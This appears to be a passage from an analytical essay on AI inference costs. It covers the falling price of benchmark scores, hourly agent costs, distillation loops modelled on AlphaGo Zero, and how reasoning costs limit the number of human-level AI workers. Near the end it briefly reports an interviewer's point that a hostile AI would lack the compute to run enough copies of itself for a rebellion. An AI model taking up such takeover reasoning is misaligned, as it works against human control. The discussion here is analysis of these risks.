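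The fastest recent estimate of the price decline comes from Roodman and Bye (2026), *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. They summarise a longer study of the cheapest way to reach each score on five benchmarks, covering mathematics, science, chess and other puzzles. On average, the cost fell 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In their main example, the cost of a fixed score on GPQA Diamond fell from $0.30 a question with o3 to $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later. That is over 80-fold a year, far faster than the average. The date they give for o3 is the day OpenAI released the smaller o3-mini, so it is unclear which model they mean.

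The costs they measure fall fastest when a score is new, by 66% a quarter at first and 32% a quarter two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competitors catch up. The FrontierMath example suggests another explanation, that the first model to reach a score uses a lot of compute because it is working near its own limit. The difference matters for a developer's own use of its models, because only the second explanation involves a saving in compute.

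### The uncertain starting price of o3

The o3 results on ARC-AGI-1 look like a good starting point for tracing the cost of one score, but the starting cost is very uncertain. In December 2024, a preview version of o3 scored 75.7% on a set of puzzles that ARC Prize, the benchmark's organiser, keeps mostly private. With 172 times the compute it scored 87.5%, according to a statement by ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet that the programmer Willison (2024) reproduced. That is a gain of about 5 points per tenfold increase in compute. The ceiling of 100% explains only part of why the gain was so small, because each tenfold increase multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.4, compared with four in the S-curve for the example benchmark.

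Willison's *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* reported that the cheaper setting cost $6,677 for 400 public puzzles, or about $17 each. This figure was provisional because OpenAI had not yet set a price for o3. By spring 2025, the price of o1-pro seemed a better guide. Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models* used it to put the cheaper setting at about $200 a puzzle. Dataconomy's *OpenAI's o3 costs way way more than you think* (2025) reported that ARC Prize had raised its estimate for the expensive setting from about $3,000 to about $30,000. Both increases came from the change in assumed price, since the runs were the same. A later note in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* uses the price of o3-pro instead, $80 per million tokens.

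The version of o3 that OpenAI eventually released doesn't settle the question, because it did worse on this test. It scored 41% at the low setting and 53% at the medium one, according to The Decoder. OpenAI never sold the version that scored 75.7%, so that version never had a market price.

Suppose a model released 18 months later reached 75.7% for 50 cents a puzzle. The cost would have fallen 34-fold (about tenfold a year) if it started at $17 a puzzle, or 400-fold (about 54-fold a year) if it started at $200. Most estimates of the general trend differ by less than these two annual rates do.

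### What the best result costs

Gundlach and colleagues found that while the cost of reaching a fixed score fell, the cost of running the best available model on the same benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Only five to seven models on each benchmark set a new record during the period, so the exact rates are unreliable, but the upward trend is clear enough. The low estimates, a threefold yearly rise at the frontier and a fivefold yearly fall at a fixed score, imply that performance on a fixed budget improves 59% as fast as performance at the frontier. The high estimates, an 18-fold rise and a tenfold fall, imply 44%.

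They also directly measured progress at a fixed cost, using the odds of a correct answer. On GPQA Diamond, the odds grew 3.7-fold a year among models that offered the best accuracy for their price, but only about twofold after adjusting for the cost of running them. On a logarithmic scale, progress at a fixed cost was therefore 52% of the unadjusted progress. The share was about 85% on the mock AIME and 81% on SWE-bench Verified. Ten cents bought about the same AIME performance that had cost a dollar three months earlier.

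The AIME figure complicates Ord's finding that longer reasoning accounted for 92% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain on that test. A gain can depend on long reasoning when it first appears and need much less of it a few months later. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic's next model, Claude Sonnet 4, reasoned much more concisely. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that mathematics and coding benefited from RL, which doesn't directly raise the cost of inference. Epoch AI's objection that the burden of inference is temporary therefore seems strongest for the skills developers train most heavily with RL.

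A developer building the next model can't simply wait for these costs to fall. RL on difficult tasks requires many attempts by a model working near its limits, so the cost of training probably follows the cost of running frontier benchmarks, as Gundlach and colleagues note. Cheap access to last year's abilities helps with routine parts of the work, but developers still pay frontier prices for the experiments that advance capabilities.

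### Hourly costs from a METR chart

Benchmark scores are hard to compare with wages, but METR's time horizons are easier because they are measured in hours of skilled human work. Claude Opus 4.1 had a 50% time horizon of two hours, but this figure doesn't include how long the model took or how much it cost.

Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, divides the cost of running a model on a task at its time horizon by the hours the task takes a person. If time horizons and costs per task both triple in a year, this hourly cost stays the same. If costs grow faster than time horizons, agents become less competitive with people even as they complete longer tasks. There was reason to suspect that costs were growing faster, since Ord estimates that between GPT-2 and the models of 2025, parameter counts grew about 4,000-fold and tokens per task about 100,000-fold.

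Ord used a chart from METR's evaluation of GPT-5, which plots the time horizon each model reaches against the amount spent per task. METR couldn't just give him the costs of its tests, because it runs each model until extra compute stops helping, and often well beyond that point. Its total spending can therefore be many times what the result required.

Both axes of the chart are logarithmic, so a constant hourly cost appears as a straight line with a slope of 1. For each model, Ord drew the line for the lowest hourly cost that touched the model's curve, and called the point where they touch the sweet spot. Beyond that point, making a task 1% longer raises its cost by more than 1%. He also marked a saturation point, where a 1% longer task costs 10% more.

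| Worker | Task | Cost per human hour of work |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineer | Any length | about $120 |
| Grok 4 | At its sweet spot | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | Where its gains level off | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 45 minutes | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours | $120 |
| o3 | At its sweet spot | $40 |
| o3 | 1.5 hours | $350 |

For GPT-5, these figures imply a cost of about $10 for a 45-minute task and $240 for a two-hour one. The second task is 2.7 times as long and costs about 25 times as much, so the exponent γ from the comparison between tokens and human time is about 3.3 over this range. By definition, γ is 1 at every model's sweet spot and 10 at its saturation point, so no model has a single γ. An agent can be far cheaper than a person on short tasks but no cheaper on tasks a few times longer.

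These costs are for agents that fail half the time. If someone can recognise a failure immediately and start again, and the attempts are independent, each success costs on average twice as much as a single attempt. If a person needs an hour to find out that the work is wrong, their time adds another $120.

Models on the chart with longer time horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, both at their sweet spots and at their saturation points. Ord took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially and that practical uses of agents would fall further and further behind METR's trend. But he compared only a small selection of models, didn't plot their hourly costs against their release dates, and didn't calculate the strength of the correlation. Some models also didn't submit answers until their budget was nearly gone, which distorted the ends of their curves.

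METR had estimated the prices of some OpenAI models from those of o1, and Ord suspected the estimates were several times too high. Correcting them could move o3's cost from above an engineer's to well below it. A later METR chart that counted tokens instead of dollars showed a similar correlation, with a smaller gap between OpenAI's models and the others. By February 2026, the result was described in a thread involving Tremlett and Ord as only "weak evidence of a noisy trend". The result is a good reason to publish costs alongside time horizons, but it can't establish how fast hourly costs are rising.

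### Price per token and price per task

The cost of a task is the price of a token multiplied by the number of tokens used. On FrontierMath, the price of a token rose but the cost of the task fell. The cost of a task can also rise while the price of a token falls. Mint's *Cutting-edge AI was supposed to get cheaper. It's more expensive than ever* estimates that a simple chatbot answer takes 50 to 500 tokens and an agent's workflow takes 100,000 to over a million. Moving from a 500-token answer to a million-token workflow costs 200 times as much even after a tenfold cut in the price of a token. The customer is buying much more work, though, so the larger bill doesn't mean a simple answer became more expensive.

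With Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic cut by 75% what it charges to store text that a model will reuse. According to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026), the average cost of a task on one widely used index still rose from $3.14 with Fable 5, the previous model, to $3.69 with Fable 5.1, because the new model's answers and reasoning cost more.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), the most careful study of token prices, finds a much slower fall than the estimates for fixed scores. It combines 21,024 posted prices with a capability scale based on 4,605 benchmark scores, and uses a regression to estimate how prices changed from month to month for models of equal capability. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token at equal capability fell about 40% a year, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. The prices of existing models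 fell only 7%, because companies rarely cut the price of a model already on sale. Nearly all the improvement came from new models that offered more capability for a similar price.

A 40% fall divides the price by about 1.7 each year, compared with 13 in Roodman and Bye's estimate. Zhu averages over the market, while Roodman and Bye follow someone who always switches to the cheapest adequate model. But even the cheapest capable models in Zhu's data became only 37% to 57% cheaper per token each year. Much of the remaining gap could come from tasks needing fewer tokens, which the price per token doesn't measure, although the studies also cover different periods and levels of performance.

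Zhu's result depends heavily on the period measured. February and September 2025 account for half the fall, because cheap and capable models such as DeepSeek's R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data in those months. Starting the calculation a month later reduces the annual fall from 40% to 35%. The index didn't fall between January and July 2026, though the uncertainty interval for those months is consistent with a modest fall or rise.

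For the price per completed task, even the direction depends on the window.

| Period and method | Estimated yearly change in price per task | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to July 2026, one regression | +36% | −46% to +326% |
| September 2025 to July 2026, seven-month windows | +120% | −15% to +475% |
| March to July 2026, thirteen-month windows | −38% | −77% to +86% |

Zhu concludes that these data can't show whether tasks became cheaper, and has withdrawn a per-task result from an earlier version of the paper. The main problem is that the token counts come from a single set of measurements in summer 2026, and Zhu had to apply them to all the earlier months. The data also include only 14 of the 87 models that were at some point the cheapest way to reach a given score in the longer study behind Roodman and Bye's article. Zhu's result therefore doesn't contradict the 13-fold estimate,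 but it shows that falling token prices can't confirm it.

### Cheap scores and useful work

Falling prices on benchmarks may overstate the savings on real work. Epoch AI notes that heavily distilled models tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks and to be more brittle elsewhere. If a cheap model matches an expensive one on a benchmark but fails more often at real work, the cost of reaching a given score falls faster than the cost of doing the work.

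Zhu's audit was able to test nine of the ten benchmarks that link older and newer models on the capability scale, and six showed patterns consistent with models having seen the questions in training. Removing those six left the ranking of models almost unchanged but lowered the value assigned to the gaps between them. The estimated annual decline in token prices shrank from 40% to 29% with Zhu's main method, and from 59% to 32% with a simpler one. Differences in timing between models could also produce these patterns, so they don't prove contamination. But the results suggest that a stable ranking of models can make a trend look secure even when its size depends heavily on a few questionable tests.

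Useful work also involves costs that don't fall with the price of a model. A reader of Roodman and Bye mentioned retries, checks and the person who approves the result. Suppose a task costs $10 to run and $10 to check. If the running cost falls 13-fold in a year, the total drops from $20 to about $10.77, and further falls in the running cost can save at most another 77 cents. Better automatic checks could lower the cost of checking, but they would have to be reliable enough for people to stop repeating them.

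Prices may also start to fall more slowly. Epoch AI expects that below some size a model can't have strong general abilities as an agent, however well its developer distils it. Roodman and Bye's figures are also a reason for caution about extrapolating the rapid fall that follows a new record. At 66% a quarter, a cost would fall about 5,600-fold in two years. If the rate declined steadily to 32% over that time, the cost would still fall about 350-fold. Another reader pointed out that AI companies use investors' money to sell at a loss, so prices could rise even if the technology keeps improving.

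An agent's high cost matters less if a person would cost more for the same work. At $13 an hour, Grok 4 costs over 30 times as much as at its sweet spot, but still only about a ninth as much as the human engineer in Ord's comparison. If an agent can first complete a task at ten times the human cost, reaching the human cost takes about 11 months when the agent's cost falls 13-fold a year, 17 months when it falls fivefold and two years when it falls 3.2-fold. Starting from a hundred times the human cost doubles each of these delays. If each new ability arrives at a higher multiple of the human cost than the last, as Ord fears, the delay grows with each one, and abilities become affordable at a slower pace than new ones appear.

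## Whether a model can be trained on its own expensive reasoning

Part of the fall in prices comes from distillation, in which developers train a cheap model to copy the outputs of an expensive system. That system is usually a larger model, but it could also be the same model with far more inference compute. If training makes the model's quick answers as good as its slow ones were, the developer can add the extra inference again, starting from a higher level of performance.

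In each round of this loop, the model first uses a lot of inference compute on a batch of problems, either by reasoning at length or by making many attempts. A verifier then selects the good answers, and training makes the model more likely to give those answers quickly. The next round starts with harder problems.

Suppose a model solves one kind of problem 5% of the time and a harder kind 0.05% of the time. With 100 attempts, it almost always solves a problem of the easier kind but has only a 5% chance of solving one of the harder kind. If training on the successes raises the two rates to 50% and 1%, the easier kind takes two attempts on average instead of 20, and 100 attempts give a 63% chance of solving the harder kind.

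RL training already resembles this loop, but it tends to lengthen the model's reasoning. The loop saves compute only if the model learns to reach the same answer with less reasoning.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed the general scheme, known as iterated distillation and amplification. In Christiano (2017), *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, amplification means calling a model many times to get a better answer than a single call gives, for instance by splitting a question into parts. Distillation trains the model to give the better answer in a single call. Amplifying the improved model then produces still better answers to train on, and the cycle repeats until amplification no longer produces anything the model can learn.

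### How AlphaGo Zero used the loop

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero is the best-known success. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues started with a randomly initialised neural network and no human games. Given a board position, the network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. During training, a search ran 1,600 simulations before each move, using the network to decide which continuations to explore. The search usually found stronger moves than the network did alone.

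The program played against itself with these stronger moves. Training then shifted the network's move probabilities towards those from the search, and its estimate of the winner towards the actual result. The improved network made the next search stronger.

After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. A larger network, trained for 40 days, reached an Elo rating of 5,185 with five seconds of search per move. Ord's essay for Forethought puts the best human players in the low 3,000s, and a lead of 200 points corresponds to winning about 75% of games. Without any search, the larger network had a rating of 3,055, about the level of a human professional.

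The longer run included 29 million games. At 25,000 games per round, that is about 1,160 rounds, as Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, points out, or one every 50 minutes on average. According to DeepMind's announcement, Silver and Hassabis (2017), *AlphaGo Zero*, each round improved the system by a small amount. The ratings give an idea of how small. At the end, search added 2,130 points to the network's rating. If it had added that much throughout, and training had kept even 1% of the benefit each round, the network would have gained about 25,000 points, far more than the difference between random play and the finished system.

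The loop stopped helping when the network could no longer get much better at predicting the search. In theory, the network alone would then have won about one game in 200,000 against the full system, so much of the benefit of search still required running it.

### The arithmetic of repeated rounds

Suppose ability has no upper limit, and that using m times the inference adds b log₁₀(m) points. If training keeps a share r of that gain at the original running cost, n rounds add

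n × r × b log₁₀(m)

points. They cost about n × m units, where one unit is the compute for a quick answer to every problem in the batch. Training adds little to this if the developer keeps one attempt in a hundred, because training on a token takes only about three times as much compute as generating it.

With b at 30, m at 100 and r at 0.5, the extra inference adds 60 points in each round, and training keeps 30 of them. Six rounds therefore gain 180 points for about 600 units. Gaining 180 points from inference alone would take 10^(180/30) = 1,000,000 units, and the user would need that much again for every new batch. The trained model uses the same amount of compute per batch as it did before training.

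| Points gained | Inference alone | Loop, every round costs the same | Loop, each round costs twice the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 60 | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| 90 | 1,000 | 300 | 700 |
| 120 | 10,000 | 400 | 1,500 |
| 180 | 1,000,000 | 600 | 6,300 |

The loop uses more compute than inference alone for small gains and less for large ones, because its total compute is the sum of successive rounds, while inference alone has to multiply its compute for each further gain. The loop loses some of this advantage if later rounds need more compute. If each round needs twice as much as the last, returns become log-linear again, but with a slope of about 100 points per tenfold increase in compute instead of 30. If each needs ten times as much, the slope is back to 30, and the remaining benefit is that the developer spends the compute once instead of for every answer.

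The example also assumes that the verifier is reliable, that extra inference keeps adding as much as before, that there are always new problems of suitable difficulty, and that the model goes on trying a wide range of approaches. If any of these assumptions fails, the gain per round shrinks. If the first round gains 30 points and each later round gains half as much as the one before, the total gain can never exceed 60 points, however many rounds the developer runs.

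### The loop in board games

Board games satisfy most of these assumptions. The rules determine the winner, and an opponent that improves at the same rate provides problems of suitable difficulty. If every round used the same amount of compute and raised a player's rating by the same amount, the rating would rise in proportion to total training compute.

Jones trained AlphaZero, which learns from its own search, to play Hex and found that the best rating rose by about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in training compute, until the program played perfectly. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) found the same logarithmic relationship in Connect Four and Pentago, with a gain of about 220 points per tenfold increase. Better players took more compute to improve, probably partly because of network size. The best size grew with roughly the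 0.62 power of compute, and larger networks needed more games before they became the best choice for their compute budget.

In Hex, the loop's advantage over search alone was also small. Ten times the training compute replaced about 15 times the search, so the slope for training was log₁₀(15), or 1.18, times the slope for search. On the scale of the example, that is 35 points per tenfold increase in compute instead of 30. The loop would produce that slope if each round used about seven times as much compute as the last.

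Elo is itself a logarithmic scale, however. Neumann and Gros define strength so that a player's odds of beating an opponent equal the ratio of their strengths, and a rating is 400 times the logarithm of strength. A rating that rises linearly with the logarithm of compute therefore means that strength grows as a power of compute. Ten times the compute multiplied the odds of winning by about 3.5 in Connect Four and Pentago and by about 18 in Hex. These could be excellent returns if the goal is to win. But the loop's compute had to be multiplied to get them, so board games don't support the claim that Elo rises in proportion to compute.

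Jones noticed that a Hex player with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of games. The odds would be the same if each player drew random numbers in proportion to its compute and the highest number won. He suggests that Hex may work the same way, with each player having a pool of strategies proportional to its compute, though he says the match may be a coincidence.

### Copying long reasoning and learning to do without it

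Language models can learn from expensive reasoning. In 2025, DeepSeek trained smaller models on solutions from R1, and the Nvidia and Microsoft models that needed little RL had also learned from other models' reasoning.

To complete the loop, a model has to match its own earlier performance with fewer tokens, and this kind of distillation doesn't achieve that. A small model that imitates R1 also writes long chains, and its answers take less compute mainly because each token does. It also learns from a stronger teacher, so the process spreads an existing ability without improving on the best available model.

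There is some evidence that models can be trained on their own expensive reasoning. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) compares models trained only to produce answers with models trained only to judge whether their own answers are correct. Across three models and six benchmarks, the models trained as judges reached comparable accuracy with much shorter reasoning. The paper attributes this to the models learning when a check was worth making and skipping redundant ones. Once that waste is gone, though, shortening the reasoning further requires the model to take larger steps.

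A model produces each token with a forward pass through a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can compute in one step. If there are 100 layers, an immediate answer allows 100 layer computations in sequence, while a chain of 10,000 tokens allows up to a million. Training can replace the chain when there is a pattern to recognise, as when a strong Go player sees a good move at once. But when each step depends on the exact result of the last, as in a long calculation, there may be no pattern that lets the model skip steps.

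Epoch AI notes that reasoning ability within a single forward pass appears to be increasing exponentially. This is encouraging for the loop, since tasks that once took long chains of reasoning may come to need far fewer tokens. But RL doesn't seem to be driving the trend, and part of it may require larger models, which use more compute per token. The trend is therefore only weak evidence that models are learning from their own long reasoning to solve the same tasks with less of it.

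### Who checks the answers

In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) tested a version of the loop in which a model has no outside help. Each puzzle involved people who either always tell the truth or always lie, and the model had to work out who was who. It wrote several solutions to each puzzle, judged each solution repeatedly, and kept only those on which its judgments mostly agreed. Training then made the solutions it judged correct more likely than those it judged wrong.

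The 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 originally solved 31.0% of the test puzzles. Its best results after one, two and three rounds of training on its own judgments were 40.7%, 43.3% and 44.1%. The gains were 9.7, 2.6 and 0.8 points, each less than a third of the one before, and the last is within the noise. A single round using the true answers did better than three self-judged rounds, reaching 46.6%. One self-judged round followed by one using the true answers reached 53.2%.

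With self-judged training, larger models came closer to the results of training on true answers. The table compares the best single round of self-judged training, which sometimes included revisions based on the model's own feedback, with a round that used the true answers.

| Gemma 3 model | Before training | Self-judged | True answers | Share of the gain achieved without true answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
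| 1 billion parameters | 7.8% | 8.4% | 12.5% | 13% |
| 4 billion | 31.0% | 42.2% | 46.6% | 72% |
| 12 billion | 47.5% | 52.8% | 53.6% | 87% |

This is the most hopeful result for the loop, because better models might also become better judges. All three models are tiny by 2026 standards, and the trend may well continue in larger ones. But in a working loop the problems would get harder too, so the model would keep having to judge answers near the limit of its ability, where Qi and colleagues found even the 27-billion-parameter Gemma unreliable.

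Self-judged training also improved the 4-billion-parameter model much less on ordinary mathematics problems, many of which had no automatically checkable answer. Its score rose by 1.6 points on MATH500 and 2.9 points on a test of word problems with tables. Qi and colleagues suspect that the model couldn't distinguish plausible mistakes from sound arguments, though the training problems also differed from the test questions.

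An unreliable verifier does more harm over repeated rounds of training than in a single round. If the model judges its own answers, training on the wrong ones it approved may also make it more likely to approve similar errors in the next round.

A formal proof checker avoids most of this. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) describes a system that invents programming tasks in Rust and trains on solutions that a checker can prove correct. Its results improved smoothly with more generated questions and more rounds. This is close to the loop in AlphaGo Zero, but a proof only shows that a program meets its specification, not that the specification describes something anyone wants.

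Most other studies also use tasks whose answers are easy to check. A literature survey in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) found that work on self-play, in which a model sets itself tasks and solves them, focuses on checkable areas such as mathematics and programming. Creative writing and forming scientific hypotheses have received much less attention.

Christiano's scheme is meant to handle such tasks by splitting them into parts the model can already do. OpenAI has described a version in which people do the splitting at first, and distinguishes it from AlphaGo Zero's method, which strengthens a training signal that already exists. According to a comment on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, that signal helps so much because even two players making random moves eventually produce a winner, which keeps the network's estimates tied to real outcomes. A model that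 only consults copies of itself has no equivalent signal.

### New problems and lost variety

Even with a perfect verifier, the loop runs out of useful problems if the model solves all or none of the ones it has. The model can invent more, but *SPICE* (2025) reports that most self-play methods for language models improve at first and then quickly meet fundamental barriers. In the paper's method, one copy of the model writes questions from real documents, and another answers them without seeing the documents. This raised results by an average of 8.9% in mathematics and 9.8% in general reasoning. The documents provide fresh material and reliable answers, so the system still depends on knowledge from outside the loop.

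*Propose, Solve, Verify* found that self-play worked well only if the system took difficulty into account and proposed diverse questions.

The solutions can also lose variety. Suppose a model uses an unusual method in 1% of its solutions, and each round trains it to imitate a random sample of 100. There is a 37% chance that the first sample doesn't include the method, in which case the model may stop using it. If nothing favours the method and no new data arrive, it has a 99% chance of eventually disappearing. *G-Zero* (2026) warns that repeated training on unfiltered synthetic text risks model collapse, the general form of this problem. Filtering for correct answers and adding human text reduce the risk, but rare methods may still disappear if the filter checks only correctness.

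So far, self-play seems to help models use their existing abilities better more than it gives them a steady supply of new ones. In the puzzle experiments, self-judged training raised the share of problems solved on the first attempt but left the share solved within 32 attempts largely unchanged. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that a small coding model trained through self-play still did no better than its base model when both had many attempts. Such tests can miss new abilities on long tasks, as they can with RL. But a training loop that only makes the model choose its best existing answers more often will stop improving it once it chooses them reliably.

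The type of amplification probably matters. Picking the best of many short attempts can only find answers the model already gives occasionally. Search or a long chain of reasoning can combine steps into an answer the model would almost never give in one short attempt. AlphaGo Zero used search, which may be why it improved so far beyond its starting point.

### Revived pretraining or recursive self-improvement

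Ord describes two ways developers could use inference during training. In the more modest one, a reasoning model writes high-quality text for pretraining the next base model. Ord notes that the web has about 30 times as many tokens as GPT-4's pretraining used, but that good text is scarce. Court documents showed that Meta's Llama 3 team turned to LibGen, a collection of pirated books, because the team couldn't reach GPT-4's level without it. A reasoning model could write proofs and programs until some pass a check, or edit essays over several rounds and keep the best. It could also grade existing documents so that developers can discard the poor ones.

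The compute needed to generate new text limits this approach. Suppose a developer keeps one in every hundred tokens that a model generates, and trains another model of the same size on the kept tokens. Generating a hundred tokens takes about 200 operations per parameter, while training on the one that is kept takes about six. Producing the text therefore takes 33 times as much compute as training on it, and making 3% of the training data this way would double the compute needed for pretraining. Grading existing documents takes much less compute, because the model only has to read them.

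If this works, it removes a shortage of data and lets pretraining continue, but the returns would still follow the pretraining curve.

In Ord's more dramatic scenario, developers repeat amplification and distillation many times, as DeepMind did. Each round could be much shorter than the gap between major pretraining runs, and a language model trained this way might improve its own general intelligence. Ord considers this a plausible form of recursive self-improvement but lists several ways it could fail. It might level off quickly, need ever larger models, take too many rounds or too long per round, or require years of engineering. It might also work only in areas such as mathematics and programming, so that the model becomes superhuman there without becoming generally superintelligent.

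Sceptics expect the loop to stop early because checkable problems are scarce and skills transfer unreliably. The RL experiments on mathematics used about 50,000 problems. At 10,000 tokens per solution, solving each problem once would produce 500 million tokens. Matching the roughly 10 trillion tokens that GPT-4 trained on would take 20,000 solutions per problem, and most of them would teach the model very little. Generated problems could supply some of the missing data, but mostly in areas where a program can check the answers. Progress there may not transfer to other areas, as Qwen's mixed results after training on mathematics suggest.

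AlphaGo Zero shows that such a loop can work, but it doesn't resolve this objection, because a game provides unlimited problems whose results are certain, and the program only had to play Go.

No public experiment has shown a general language model improving steadily over dozens of rounds with a fixed number of tokens per answer and without rapidly rising costs. Ord wrote in October 2025 that no lab was known to have used the method successfully with language models, which he thought was a reason for caution about its usefulness. OpenAI reportedly trained o3 on data from many runs of o1, but even if true, that would be only one round. A company could also run many rounds privately, so outsiders might not learn of a success until it released the finished model.

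## How the cost of reasoning limits the first human-level systems

Unless developers can make such a loop work, the first AI system to match people at some job will probably need long reasoning or many attempts for every task. Many arguments for a fast takeoff were instead based on the assumption that a human-level system would cost a great deal to train but very little to run, so its developer could immediately run enough copies to form a very large workforce.

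### From a training fleet to a workforce

The older expectation follows from the arithmetic of training. If a developer trains a model on 10 trillion tokens in 100 days, its chips process about 1.2 million tokens per second. Generating a token takes a third as many operations as training on one, so the same chips could afterwards generate about 3.5 million tokens per second, enough to run 350,000 copies of the model at 10 tokens per second each. This number doesn't depend on the model's size, because a larger model also needs more chips to train it in the same time. Chips generate text less efficiently than they train on it, so the real number would be lower, but the developer would still have a very large workforce on the day training ends.

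Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2024 of "millions" of copies of an AI system, and Ord uses Amodei's estimate that AI systems work at 10 to 100 times human speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* expects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to run about a million copies of a superintelligent system on 6% of its compute, with each copy thinking 50 times as fast as a person.

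### Dividing the fleet by a larger number

Heavy inference changes the calculation because

number of workers = available inference compute / compute per worker

If a developer has enough compute to run 1,000,000 instances at ordinary effort, but human-level work takes 100 times as much reasoning, it can run only 10,000 human-level workers. Ord writes that the developer can deploy the system on 1% as many tasks as an equally capable model that got its ability from pretraining.

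Using 100 times as much reasoning can reduce either the number of workers or their speed. If the additional reasoning consists of parallel attempts, each worker occupies 100 instances. If it is one long chain, a million workers can still run at once, but each takes 100 times as long to finish a task. At Amodei's speeds, they would then work at between a tenth of human speed and human speed. Both arrangements complete the same amount of work per day. The AI 2027 workforce, for example, would become either 10,000 copies at 50 times human speed or a million at half human speed.

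The shortage shrinks as costs fall. If the cost of the same work falls by a factor of f each year, a developer with a fixed budget recovers the lost factor of 100 in ln(100) / ln(f) years. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, a rate at which the recovery takes two to three years. Only the algorithmic part of the decline, about 3.2-fold a year, helps a developer get more from the chips it already has.

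A developer can also add chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the whole industry's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold.

| Source of the improvement | Yearly factor | Time to recover a factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|
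| Better algorithms on the same chips | 3.2 | 4.0 years |
| World growth in capacity to run agents | 4.6 | 3.0 years |
| Falling prices, low estimate | 5 | 2.9 years |
| Falling prices, high estimate | 10 | 2.0 years |
| Better algorithms and a fleet that quadruples yearly | 12.8 | 1.8 years |

A developer can't quickly close the gap by renting more chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so renting all the rest would have increased its AI workforce only seven- to tenfold.

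### How much compute one worker needs

The compute per worker is hard to estimate even for an existing model. In October 2025, Epoch AI tried to estimate how many "digital workers" OpenAI could deploy with GPT-5, counting only tasks the model could already do. It estimated from OpenAI's chips that GPT-5 could generate 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day, and from ChatGPT's usage that the model was generating about 20 trillion. It settled on a median of 19 trillion and then considered how many tokens replace one person's eight-hour day.

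| Basis for the estimate | Tokens per working day | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Human thought, at 380 words a minute | 240,000 | 80 million |
| GPT-5 on METR's software tasks, low | 800,000 | 24 million |
| GPT-5 on METR's software tasks, high | 8 million | 2.4 million |

Combining the approaches gave a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. If each worker needed 100 times as much reasoning, the median would fall to 70,000. The top of the interval is about 750 times the bottom, so the uncertainty in the original estimate matters more here than the extra reasoning.

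The number of workers a fleet can support also depends on the task. On the METR chart that Ord analysed, GPT-5 cost about nine times as much per hour of equivalent human work on two-hour tasks as on 45-minute ones, so the same fleet would support only about a ninth as many workers on the longer tasks.

Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the chips shipped worldwide through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once using a frontier model. If each agent did 100 times as much reasoning, the same chips could run only 330,000 to 1.7 million, across all companies and uses.

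### Falling prices instead of a launch day

In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord supposes that AI transforms the world at the level of a GPT-6. That is two generations beyond GPT-4 and would take 10,000 times its pretraining compute. If developers reach that level through inference instead, he estimates that each use of the system would cost 10,000 times as much, so an AI worker that would have cost $1 an hour would cost $10,000 an hour.

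A rule of thumb from his earlier paper for Forethought provides a check on this. By this rule, a tenfold increase in inference is equivalent to 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pretraining, so replacing four tenfold increases in pretraining takes 4 / 0.7 ≈ 5.7 tenfold increases in inference, or about 500,000 times the compute. But the model with more pretraining would also cost more to run. If its developer increased parameters and training data equally, it would have 100 times as many parameters and use 100 times as much compute per token. The system that relies on inference would therefore cost about 5,000 times as much per task as the model with more pretraining, which is reasonably close to Ord's figure.

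The first human-level systems could therefore cost more than the people they might replace. Epoch AI estimates that an hour of software work takes 100,000 to a million tokens, which would cost $1 to $10 with GPT-5, compared with $50 to $100 for an engineer. With 100 times as much reasoning, the AI would cost $100 to $1,000. This would weaken one of the feedback loops behind a fast takeoff, in which a developer rents out cheap AI workers at a large profit, buys more chips and runs more workers. Ord points out that expensive tiers may not even increase revenue, because a version at ten times the price brings in less money than the cheaper one if it keeps fewer than a tenth of the customers.

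Ord concludes that heavy use of inference compute reduces the immediate impact of the first human-level systems. Most people would gain access in stages as the price fell, perhaps by half every few months, rather than all at once on the day of release. He warns that the price could stop falling while the systems are still too expensive for almost every task.

People could study the system before it became common. Ord suggests that even at a million dollars an hour, a six-hour demonstration of superhuman AI for the United Nations General Assembly could be worth the cost. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, adds that a hostile system would at first lack the compute to run enough copies of itself for a rebellion.

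In his October 2025 technical report, Ord kept the February paper's arguments about copies and cost almost unchanged, but moved the possible stall in pretraining from GPT-4 to GPT-5. He also cited Grok 4 as "inconclusive" support for assuming that most gains would come from inference at deployment, because xAI had used about 10²⁶ operations on post-training without much apparent improvement.

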